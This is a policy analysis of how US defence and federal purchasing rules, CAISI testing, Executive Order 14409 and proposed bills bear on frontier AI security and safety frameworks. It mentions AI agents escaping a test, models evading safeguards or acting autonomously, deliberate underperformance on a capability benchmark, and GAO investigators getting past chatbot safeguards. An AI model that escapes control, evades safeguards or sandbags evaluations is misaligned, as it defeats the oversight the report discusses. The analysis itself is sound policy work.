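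The department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may be of most interest to attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. On RAND's scale, this suggests a level above SL3, closer to SL4 or SL5, although Congress did not use those levels. Security must also be proportional to the risk that theft of the technology, or tampering with it, would pose to national security or foreign policy, so the department can consider harm to the public as well as to its own operations.

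To bind contractors, the department must amend its purchasing regulation, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or "take other similar action". It must build on existing frameworks where feasible, including CMMC and NIST's 800 series. That series contains SP 800-218A, the guidance on protecting weights that OMB left voluntary. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) separately directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other countries. The Defense Department could turn parts of either set of guidance into contract terms.

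Extending CMMC would spare the department from creating another system of assessors. But if the department kept CMMC's rule for deciding which computers to assess, assessments would again exclude the research cluster. It would have to decide what to assess by where the weights are, and it would need assessors who understand AI training systems.

### Gaps in section 1513

Section 1513 covers systems "acquired by" the department, so it probably would not protect the engineer's second set of weights, those of the unreleased model, until the department bought that model. The unreleased model might still get some indirect protection, since the two models may share source code or training methods, and a developer that secured the cluster for one would have little reason to leave the other exposed. But the developer's most valuable model could still lack specific legal protection.

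The definition of a covered contractor also leaves a gap, because it applies to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department. If a developer sells its model to a cloud company, and the cloud company sells access to the department, only the cloud company clearly qualifies. The department could close this gap with a flow-down clause, which would make the cloud company pass the security requirements on to the developer, though section 1513 does not expressly require one. The department also cannot impose contract terms on a company it refuses to buy from. Since their dispute over use restrictions, the department has been trying to remove Anthropic from the group of frontier developers whose security it could regulate through contracts.

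Within these limits, section 1513 applies to a contractor's work on the models the department acquires, not to the whole company. The US Congress told the department to tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's covered technologies and tasks, so a developer would not have to improve security for an unrelated video generator. But consumers who use the same model as the military would benefit from better protection of its weights, even if the developer never told them about it. For this reason, it seems plausible that the rules will influence security standards in the general market, as Crowell & Moring expects.

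A developer could avoid the cost of the security rules by giving up its defence business. Suppose it would lose $40 million a year in profit by doing so, while protecting the research cluster would cost $60 million a year. The developer would then comply only if the protection were worth at least $20 million a year to it for other reasons. Strong protection against foreign intelligence services could be expensive enough that a developer would seriously consider giving up defence work.

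### Speed and an uncertain timetable

The US Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The concern about speed is legitimate, since researchers who need permission for every experiment will run fewer of them. But the result depends on who weighs the two. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts the section with Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The paper suggests that Congress may have to press the department to take the security benefits seriously.

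A presidential memorandum of 5 June added to the pressure for speed by ordering the department to ensure it could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Once the section 1513 rules exist, faster adoption could bring new models under them sooner, but the order also gives officials a reason to avoid any rule that delays a purchase.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract terms. The department only had to send Congress an update by 16 June 2026. No framework or draft contract clause appears to have become public by mid-November, and it is unclear whether the committees received the update. CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts almost six years after the original act. At that pace, section 1513's requirements would first appear in contracts in late 2031.

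Congress has not enacted a successor for fiscal 2027. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a House proposal for a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but the programme concerns incidents within the Defense Department. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed guidance for AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting insider threats. The guidance would be directly relevant to the engineer, but the amendment makes it explicitly voluntary for contractors.

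The annual defence bill is in difficulty. A Senate vote on 14 July to begin debate on US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes needed. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version before Democrats take control of both chambers.

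### Senate bill 5601

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. Where section 1513 would require security measures, their bill would mainly require information about them. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a contractor must meet two tests to be covered:

1. It has, or is seeking, Defense Department contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total.
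2. It and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or it uses a model from a company that did.

A consulting firm with $150 million of defence contracts could therefore be covered because it builds on a frontier developer's model. Like the small firm under GSA's clause, it would have to report on matters that only the developer knows about. A developer with no large defence contracts of its own would not be directly covered, although its customers might demand the information from it.

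The defense secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue the reporting rules. Covered companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access, deal with insider threats and protect their weights from theft. As Vincent reported, they would also have to say who has access to the weights. They would submit the information with any bid and certify at least once every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

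The bill would give a contractor 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. The secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The contractor would have seven days to report a vulnerability in a model, or worrying behaviour by one, after discovering that the problem was material.

If the engineer copied the weights on 1 March and the developer discovered it on 1 June, the developer would have until 4 June to report the theft. By then it could not get the weights back, so the report would mainly help the department judge what the thief could do with the model and warn others. The regular disclosures might do more to prevent the theft. If a developer had to disclose that 300 people could copy its weights, an official might question the number, and the developer might reduce it beforehand.

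### Reports about what models do

S. 5601 is unusual because it also covers dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. It would require contractors to report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions". If OpenAI were a covered contractor, the bill would probably require it to report an incident like the one in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test. FedRAMP probably would not require such a report.

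The notification system reportedly grew out of S. 4656, a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. The text published by the US Congress lists theft of weights and some autonomous conduct by a model as reportable incidents, so the sponsors have considered the model itself, as well as engineers, as a possible insider threat.

Defining what to report will be difficult. A developer's red team tries to get models to evade their safeguards, so ordinary testing may produce many evasions. Reporting them all would make the serious ones hard to find, but a materiality test leaves the first judgment to the developer. Its seven days to report begin only when it decides that a problem is material, so a developer under commercial pressure could delay that decision.

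Under the 90-day certification, the company would describe its own security, which is the weakness that led to CMMC. A false certification could bring legal liability, but someone would still have to check whether it was accurate. Published accounts of the bill do not describe routine independent audits, and the bill's guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary.

The disclosure duty in S. 5601 covers the contractor's security practices and appears to extend beyond its defence work. It could include a research cluster that no government user touches. But the bill would not require the company to improve the cluster's security, and it is still before the Senate Armed Services Committee. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes legislation in the annual defence bill that would require AI contractors to report insider threats, so similar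 language could pass without a separate vote on S. 5601.

### Which rules reach the engineer

| Requirement | What it binds | Theft of the model already sold to the department | Theft of the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Systems the company chooses to include | Controls apply if the cluster is included | Same |
| FedRAMP | The government cloud service | Normally outside | Outside |
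| CMMC | Systems that hold or protect certain government data | Controls apply only if the cluster is one of them | Same |
| Section 1513, once in contracts | Models the department acquires, and their components | Security measures required | Probably outside until the department acquires it |
| S. 5601, if enacted | Reporting by the contractor, apparently company-wide | Controls disclosed, theft reported | Probably the same |

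Against the five elements of a safety framework, the defence measures are strongest on weights and incident reporting.

| Element | CMMC | Section 1513 | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | None | None required, though the department must identify highly capable systems | None required |
| Thresholds that trigger action | None | Greater capability leads to stricter security, but not to a delayed release | None |
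| Protection of model weights | Only inside the assessment boundary | Yes, for acquired models | Disclosure of protections, not a minimum standard |
| Controls on internal use | Access to assessed systems | Access and tampering, but not what authorised staff do with a model | Disclosure of access and of dangerous behaviour |
| Outside review or incident reporting | Outside security assessment for some contracts | Incident procedures required, outside review left to the department | Incident reports to the department, including some about model behaviour |

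Section 1513 comes closest to setting a threshold because it ties stricter security to greater model capability. Several developers' safety frameworks contain a similar rule, under which the company must protect a model's weights better if tests find dangerous capabilities. To apply Section 1513, the department will need to know which models are the most capable, but the section does not require developers to run the tests needed to find out.

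## Government testing of frontier models as a condition of sale

Under voluntary agreements with developers, the US government already tests some of the most capable AI models before release, including for their ability to help with hacking. None of the federal purchasing rules discussed so far makes these tests a condition of sale, although TechTarget has questioned whether pre-release review will stay voluntary in practice for companies bidding for government work.

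A buyer can require frontier safety testing (a floor), give bidders credit for it in scoring (a discriminator), request it but buy even if the supplier declines, or leave it out of the solicitation.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests commercial models for national security risks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, and that CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to match the Trump administration's AI policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased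 models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run tests in classified facilities.

The agreements therefore cover two elements of a safety framework, dangerous-capability tests and outside review. NIST's announcement says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention thresholds at which a developer must delay a release. Buyers may also learn little from the tests. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order.

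GSA does not appear to have required an agreement with CAISI. Google joined GSA's Multiple Award Schedule in August 2025, about nine months before CAISI announced its agreement with Google. An agreement also did not protect Anthropic's federal business. The company had let the government test its models since 2024, but in February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using them.

### What CAISI does for USAi

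USAi is GSA's platform for federal staff to try out AI models. More than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). In March, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support evaluation on the platform. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks (standard tests) and try models on real federal work. The two organizations will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

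NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions "pre-deployment assessments", a phrase that could mislead. Deployment means release to the public in CAISI's agreements with developers, but on USAi it means that an agency starts using the model. Before using a model, a benefits office might check whether it correctly summarises 200 old claims. A model could pass this check perfectly and also be good at writing malicious software.

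Neither agency's announcement makes a CAISI evaluation a condition of joining USAi. But GSA says staff can use the platform to explore models before making purchasing decisions, so it would be a convenient place to introduce such a condition. GSA showed in February that it can remove a supplier from the platform, when it suspended Anthropic's models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, amid concern that new models could find long-overlooked flaws in important software. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

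1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its capabilities reach a threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
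5. The developer and the government choose which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which may be much earlier than its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January. News reports often mistakenly describe the 30 days as ending with the public release.

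An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after technology leaders objected. One of their concerns, Tillipman writes, was that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. The final order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This disclaimer does not mention what agencies may buy. If an agency refused to buy a model the government had not reviewed, the developer could still release it to everyone else, so the refusal would not obviously conflict with the disclaimer.

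The order addresses only a small part of what a safety framework covers. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model could give expert help with a pathogen without becoming "covered". A developer whose model reaches the threshold gets an opportunity to share it with the government, but the order does not require the developer to add safeguards or delay the release.

### What followed the August deadline

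A White House official told CBS News that the government had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the document they reviewed as a draft, so officials may still have been changing it.

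The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who takes part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Other developers could be taking part without saying so.

The government was also reviewing models before it finished the framework. It worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Anthropic had less choice, because in June the government put export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Forlini reports that the controls effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen security.

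Export controls can cost a developer far more than losing a federal contract, because they can also interrupt sales to private customers. This makes it hard to tell how much federal purchasing contributes to developers' cooperation. A company that submits its next model for government testing may be thinking about federal sales, what happened to Anthropic in June, or both.

### Tillipman's argument

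Tillipman argues that federal purchasing can turn the voluntary framework into a requirement for anyone who wants government business. Her argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

**Agencies will rely on a central assessment.** Most agencies cannot judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves, and no official wants to be responsible for choosing a model that later causes a serious incident. Agencies already rely on FedRAMP for cloud security. The memorandum between CAISI and GSA shows that agencies want similar help with AI, but so far it covers only how well models do ordinary work.

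**Taking part will become a credential.** A developer that has been through the process can tell buyers about it, and an official can cite it if something goes wrong, even though a "covered" designation is a warning about a model's capabilities rather than an endorsement. The order also directs CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which ties the designation to distribution. Secrecy weakens the credential, however, because buyers who cannot see the standard learn only that a review took place.

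**The government can attach the condition without a licensing law.** Tillipman describes three routes.

Congress could pass a statute making government testing of frontier models a condition of sale, much as it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It has not done so. Senate bill 5601 comes close, but it would require reports rather than tests.

The executive branch could make testing a condition of sale through OMB memoranda and changes to the acquisition rules. It has already used this approach for political neutrality, and the Energy Department had a binding clause five months after OMB's memorandum. A national security memorandum issued days after Executive Order 14409 also directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies. According to Mondaq, mandatory cybersecurity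 directives under the order may also affect future solicitations. The most obvious recent opportunity to require testing was GSA's clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October, more than two months after the framework's deadline. The clause does not require developers to take part in the framework.

An individual agency could put the condition in a solicitation, for example by awarding five extra points to bidders that take part in the government's review. A participating bidder that scored 78 would then beat a nonparticipating bidder that scored 82, although the agency never required participation. A contracting officer could also consider participation when deciding whether a company is fit to do the work. Tillipman gives no example of a solicitation that does either. Agencies issue thousands of solicitations, and she expects outsiders to see only fragments of this kind of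 pressure, so some solicitations may already contain such terms.

**Developers will accept the terms.** Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to covered models, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman attributes this partly to their wish for federal sales. She adds that the companies can help write the framework and that cooperating is their best argument against a compulsory one. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, reported in May that the administration was using federal contracts to influence developers. But the best-documented case, the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove its use restrictions, had nothing to do with testing.

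Tillipman argues that procurement preferences become requirements, citing FedRAMP, which went from guidance to statute, and CMMC, which grew out of an earlier policy on handling sensitive information. Both examples fit her argument well, but OMB has also loosened its terms on secure software and dropped its advice on testing highly capable models. A new OMB director could also drop a preference for frontier testing, unless Congress wrote it into law.

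Tillipman shows convincingly that the government could make testing of frontier models a condition of sale, but the evidence that it has begun to do so is much weaker.

### The objection to a secret standard

Tillipman is especially concerned that if testing becomes a condition of sale, it would depend on a standard that suppliers cannot see. The NSA's director can designate a model even if its developer never asked for a decision. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives companies no rights enforceable in court. A company that lost a contract could challenge the published scoring criteria, but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind them. FedRAMP's requirements, in contrast, were public before they became compulsory in practice.

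The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

The government has good reasons to keep some of its testing methods secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and attackers could learn from published attack methods. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early access gives the government a head start on learning what new models can do, which could help it attack and defend computer systems. The column also suggests that the government may not yet have developed much of a method to keep secret.

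Tillipman accepts that the questions, attack methods, threat scenarios and detailed scoring should stay confidential, but she objects to hiding the standard as well. Suppose the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks, and a model became "covered" when it completed 60. The government could publish the threshold and a general description of the tasks without revealing any of them. Suppliers and agencies would then know roughly what the designation meant. A developer that wanted to avoid review might try to make its model score 59, but it would have to do so without seeing the tasks, and evaluators could look for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose.

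She would have CAISI publish a common method, let accredited outside assessors run the tests, and confine the NSA's classified information to an annex. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using government-funded research centres as assessors, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because they do not depend on developers for money. It concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. Cities and banks could also refer to a public method in their own contracts.

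### The White House accord and proposed laws

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems.
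- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is much closer to a safety framework than any of the government's purchasing rules are. It covers what a developer does before a model goes on sale, and its controls on hacking would apply to incidents such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic in July. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it specifies no common auditor or test method, so two companies could keep the same promise in very different ways. The published accounts do not mention thresholds for delaying a release or specific protections for model weights.

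The accord is voluntary, and IANS's account does not describe any link to federal contracts. An agency could create one by writing the accord's promises into an agreement. A contractor that then falsely reported an outside audit of its controls might be liable under the False Claims Act. According to the accord, lawmakers may eventually make its steps compulsory. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Officials could use that report to propose making the steps compulsory.

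CAISI has also published guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance's ten practices include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that an AI agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. These practices are also voluntary, though an agency could make them contract terms.

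Some proposals would regulate developers directly, which would make a purchase condition less necessary. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would create a federal system for governing frontier AI and override state laws on AI model development for three years. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards at each level and independent examiners inside the companies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The paper argues that AI has no rules equivalent to the strict procurement standards and independent tests that new weapons must pass.

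Earlier advice on purchasing focused less on frontier testing. In its *FLI Response to OMB*, written after OMB's first AI memorandum of 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked for strict criteria for model developers and wanted national security systems included. It proposed that agencies define the conditions in which they would use a system and favour bids that reduced risks within them. Those criteria concerned the agency's own use, not what the underlying model could do elsewhere.

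The table classifies the main US federal measures by how they treat frontier safety testing. Other governments may set different conditions.

| Measure | What it does | Frontier safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Let the government test models before release | Requested, separately from any purchase |
| Executive Order 14409 | Invites developers to share models with advanced cyber capabilities | Requested, separately from any purchase |
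| CAISI's work for USAi | Helps agencies evaluate models in everyday use | Absent from the announced terms |
| OMB's M-26-04 | Makes agencies request a model, system or data card, and lets them use it more broadly in scoring bids | Rewarded if an agency chooses |
| Energy Department clause | Lets officials ask about red-teaming that took place | Results requested if officials choose |
| GSA's language model clause | Lets the government run automated safety assessments | Not required of the developer |
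| White House accord | Records six companies' promises of controls and outside audits | Promised, with no reported link to contracts |
| Individual solicitations | Set terms for one purchase | Could be required or rewarded, but practice is unclear |

### Cost, competition and capacity

Since customers usually share a model, a federal testing condition could affect all of them. But if an agency required a review only of the model it was buying, a developer could sell it an older, reviewed model and release its newest one to the public without a review. To prevent this, the agency would have to require the developer to submit all its frontier models for review.

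The main cost to a large developer would probably be delay. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month at a 40% margin. If a review postponed the release by 30 days, the developer would lose about $40 million in profit. It would accept this only if it had more than that amount of profit from federal buyers at risk. The delay could be much shorter if the government and the developer ran their tests at the same time.

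Smaller companies might find a testing condition harder to meet, especially under a secret standard. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, companies outside the August briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. Officials could limit this problem by exempting less capable models. Semafor's column cites a Politico report that the vetting would focus on top-tier products from American developers and leave out cheaper ones. A small firm that resells a large developer's model should also not need its own test if the agency accepts the developer's review of the same version.

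CAISI may not have enough staff to test every model that agencies want to buy. Its 40 or so evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026 amount to about two a month. If ten developers each submitted one new version a month, CAISI would have to work five times as fast. Tillipman says CAISI already lacks the resources and legal backing it needs. Without more of both, a testing requirement could leave agencies waiting for useful software or push evaluators to do shallower tests.

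A buyer would also have to decide whether a supplier must pass the test or only take it. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help with attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. The investigators ran too few trials to compare the products, but none of the four could have met a contract requirement that a model never give such help.

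As a more modest first step, an agency could ask bidders whether CAISI had tested the exact version on offer, what kinds of risk the tests covered, and what the developer changed afterwards, and award points for the answers. This would reward developers that already cooperate without shutting out those still waiting for a test. It would also give the agency specific statements about process that it could check with CAISI.

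## Whether the pressure reaches developers that serve mainly consumers

An agency can give a developer credit for government testing only if the developer wants to sell to that agency. Consumers issue no tenders, send no questionnaires and accept the terms they are shown. Other buyers' conditions may still protect them, depending on how much of the developer's income comes from organisations and how much the consumer product shares with the product those organisations buy.

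Suppose two developers each have $10 billion in annual revenue and a 40% margin, and each thinks that refusing a condition would raise its chance of losing its organisational customers by 10 percentage points. Organisations supply 80% of the first developer's revenue and 5% of the second's, so refusing would reduce expected profit by $320 million for the first and $20 million for the second. If meeting the condition requires a company-wide practice that costs $50 million, the practice is worth adopting for the first developer but not for the second.

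### Where the developers' money comes from

No common accounting standard separates consumers, businesses and governments, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Developer | Revenue mix | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 79% pay-per-use and 21% subscriptions, January to September 2026 (company filing) | Subscriptions include individuals and businesses. Government share not separated |
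| OpenAI | About 75% from paying consumers, October 2024 (finance chief's statement) | The figure is two years old, and the business share has probably grown |
| Meta | About 98% from advertising, 2025 (company accounts) | Advertisers pay, but most users of its AI are consumers |
| xAI | $1.25 billion a month from leasing computers to Anthropic (reported from SpaceX's filing) | Split of the remaining revenue |
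| Character.AI | Consumer subscriptions and advertising, in the tens of millions of dollars a year (2025 press estimates) | Exact revenue |

Anthropic's split between business and consumer revenue is the best documented because the company listed its shares in November 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts its usage-based revenue for the first nine months of the year at $26.3 billion and its subscription revenue at $6.9 billion. Subscriptions are about 21% of the combined total, but some are business seats, so consumers probably supply less than that, although individuals can also pay for extra use. PitchBook (2026) had estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of revenue. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth well under 1% of its revenue at the 2026 rate.

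A few of Anthropic's customers have far more leverage than any city. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest supplied about 25% of revenue over the same nine months. That averages about $1.7 billion each. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, note that many customers have no long-term contract, so they can leave quickly. Anthropic has not named the five, and the prospectus figures do not show whether any of them asked about frontier safety.

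Business revenue can also give a developer reasons to relax its safeguards. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, so enforcing its own rules could cost the company much more than losing the Pentagon agreement did directly.

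Anthropic is the developer most exposed to corporate buyers, but its chatbot, Claude, has fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. If corporate buyers improved only Anthropic's practices, most chatbot users would get little direct benefit.

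xAI's figure shows why "business revenue" can mislead. The company makes the Grok chatbot, bought the social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year for exclusive use of a data centre in Memphis. Anthropic has good reason to ask who can enter the building and reach its models, but almost none to ask how xAI tests Grok.

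### xAI starts selling to the government

A consumer company can come under pressure from buyers by starting to sell to organisations. xAI started selling to them in 2025, and the order of events is a fairly good test of whether federal buyers made it publish a safety framework.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 |
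| February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft framework and promises a revised version within three months |
| May 2025 | The deadline for the revised version passes |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a published safety report |
| 14 July 2025 | The Defense Department announces an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million |
| 31 July 2025 | xAI says it will sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
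| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes its finished framework and a safety report on Grok 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA announces that agencies can buy Grok for 42 cents each |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces a testing agreement with xAI |

The draft came five months before the Pentagon agreement, in the month that the Seoul promise fell due. Expected federal business may still have had some influence, since a company can prepare for a sale well in advance, but the Seoul promise is enough to explain the draft.

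The Defense Department did not require a finished framework. It gave xAI an agreement with the same maximum value as those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which had published frameworks by then. xAI had only a draft, written for future models, and was two months past its own deadline for finishing it. The department could have made the award conditional on a final version.

Buyers more plausibly influenced the finished framework, which xAI published 37 days after the Pentagon announcement and 36 days before GSA's. Either customer might have asked for it privately. However, 20 days before publishing it, xAI had announced that it would sign the EU chapter, which requires a framework. Neither agency's announcement presented a framework as a condition of the deal. The dates alone can't show whether either agency prompted the framework, though a contract clause or an email from a contracting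 officer could.

GSA seems to have reacted more to Grok's visible behavior. In early July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and Wired reported the next month that GSA had dropped xAI from a planned announcement as a result. GSA still made its agreement with xAI in September. A buyer can read about offensive posts in the news but would see no such evidence that a developer had not tested whether its model helps with biological weapons.

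Security certificates are harder to place in this sequence. xAI tells its API customers that it is SOC 2 Type II compliant, but that statement does not give the date the first audit began, so it does not show whether xAI sought the report before or after courting federal customers.

CAISI announced its testing agreement with xAI almost ten months after the Pentagon award. CAISI may have tested Grok informally before then, but xAI did not need an announced testing agreement to make its first federal sales. SpaceX was also among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements.

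### Other reasons to publish a framework

Meta's customers had even less reason to demand a framework. Almost all its revenue comes from advertisers, who are buying people's attention. They have occasionally put pressure on the company over content because their brands appeared beside it, as in a 2020 boycott over hate speech, but they have much less reason to ask who can copy Meta's model weights.

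Meta nevertheless published a framework in February 2025. It had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, so the framework was not a precondition for military use. GSA did not announce its own arrangement for agencies to use Llama until September 2025. Because agencies could download the models free, GSA had no large payment to withhold.

Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the same month as Meta and xAI. The four companies have very different customers, but all had made the Seoul promise with the same deadline. This is good evidence that the promise determined when they published. The timing does not explain why they made the promise. Some may have wanted to reassure business customers as well as governments considering regulation.

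The Seoul commitments cannot explain the earliest frameworks, which were published months before the summit. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. The companies' concern about severe risks, their employees' views and the prospect of regulation are plausible causes. Corporate demand may also have been a cause, though a bank asking for a SOC 2 report would not have required either document.

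The EU code came too late to explain why Meta or xAI first published a framework, but it may have affected what xAI did next. The code's safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to adopt a framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Meta, which had already published its framework, refused to sign the code in July 2025. Developers that do not sign are still subject to the underlying EU law, including its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure their models.

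California's SB 53 took effect later still, in January 2026, so it did not cause the 2025 publications, though companies may have anticipated it. Its main effect is to require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines these as developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

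SB 53 also covers much more of what matters for frontier safety than the purchasing rules do. A large developer must explain how it:

- Tests for catastrophic risks and sets the thresholds it uses.
- Protects the weights of unreleased models.
- Manages risks from using models internally.
- Uses outside assessors.

The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. It still chooses many of the details of its framework, including the thresholds, so the law does not guarantee that the framework will be strict. But the law applies whether the developer sells to businesses or consumers.

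Investors may also put pressure on developers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes a warning that Anthropic added to its prospectus in November. The company said that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so it has reason to describe the state of its framework accurately. But securities law does not require the framework to be strict, and investors may object to safeguards that delay a profitable release.

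### Conditions that arrive through a cloud host

A developer that never negotiates with corporate buyers may still depend on a cloud provider that does. A bank, for example, can buy a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft under its existing cloud contract. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Financial Express. A cloud provider that insisted on a safety test could therefore put a large part of a developer's income at risk.

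Grok is a test of whether such conditions also change the consumer product. In May 2025 Microsoft began hosting Grok 3 on its Azure cloud, with more controls for corporate customers than xAI may have offered through its own API. This was a separate offering, and Microsoft, not xAI, supplied many of the controls.

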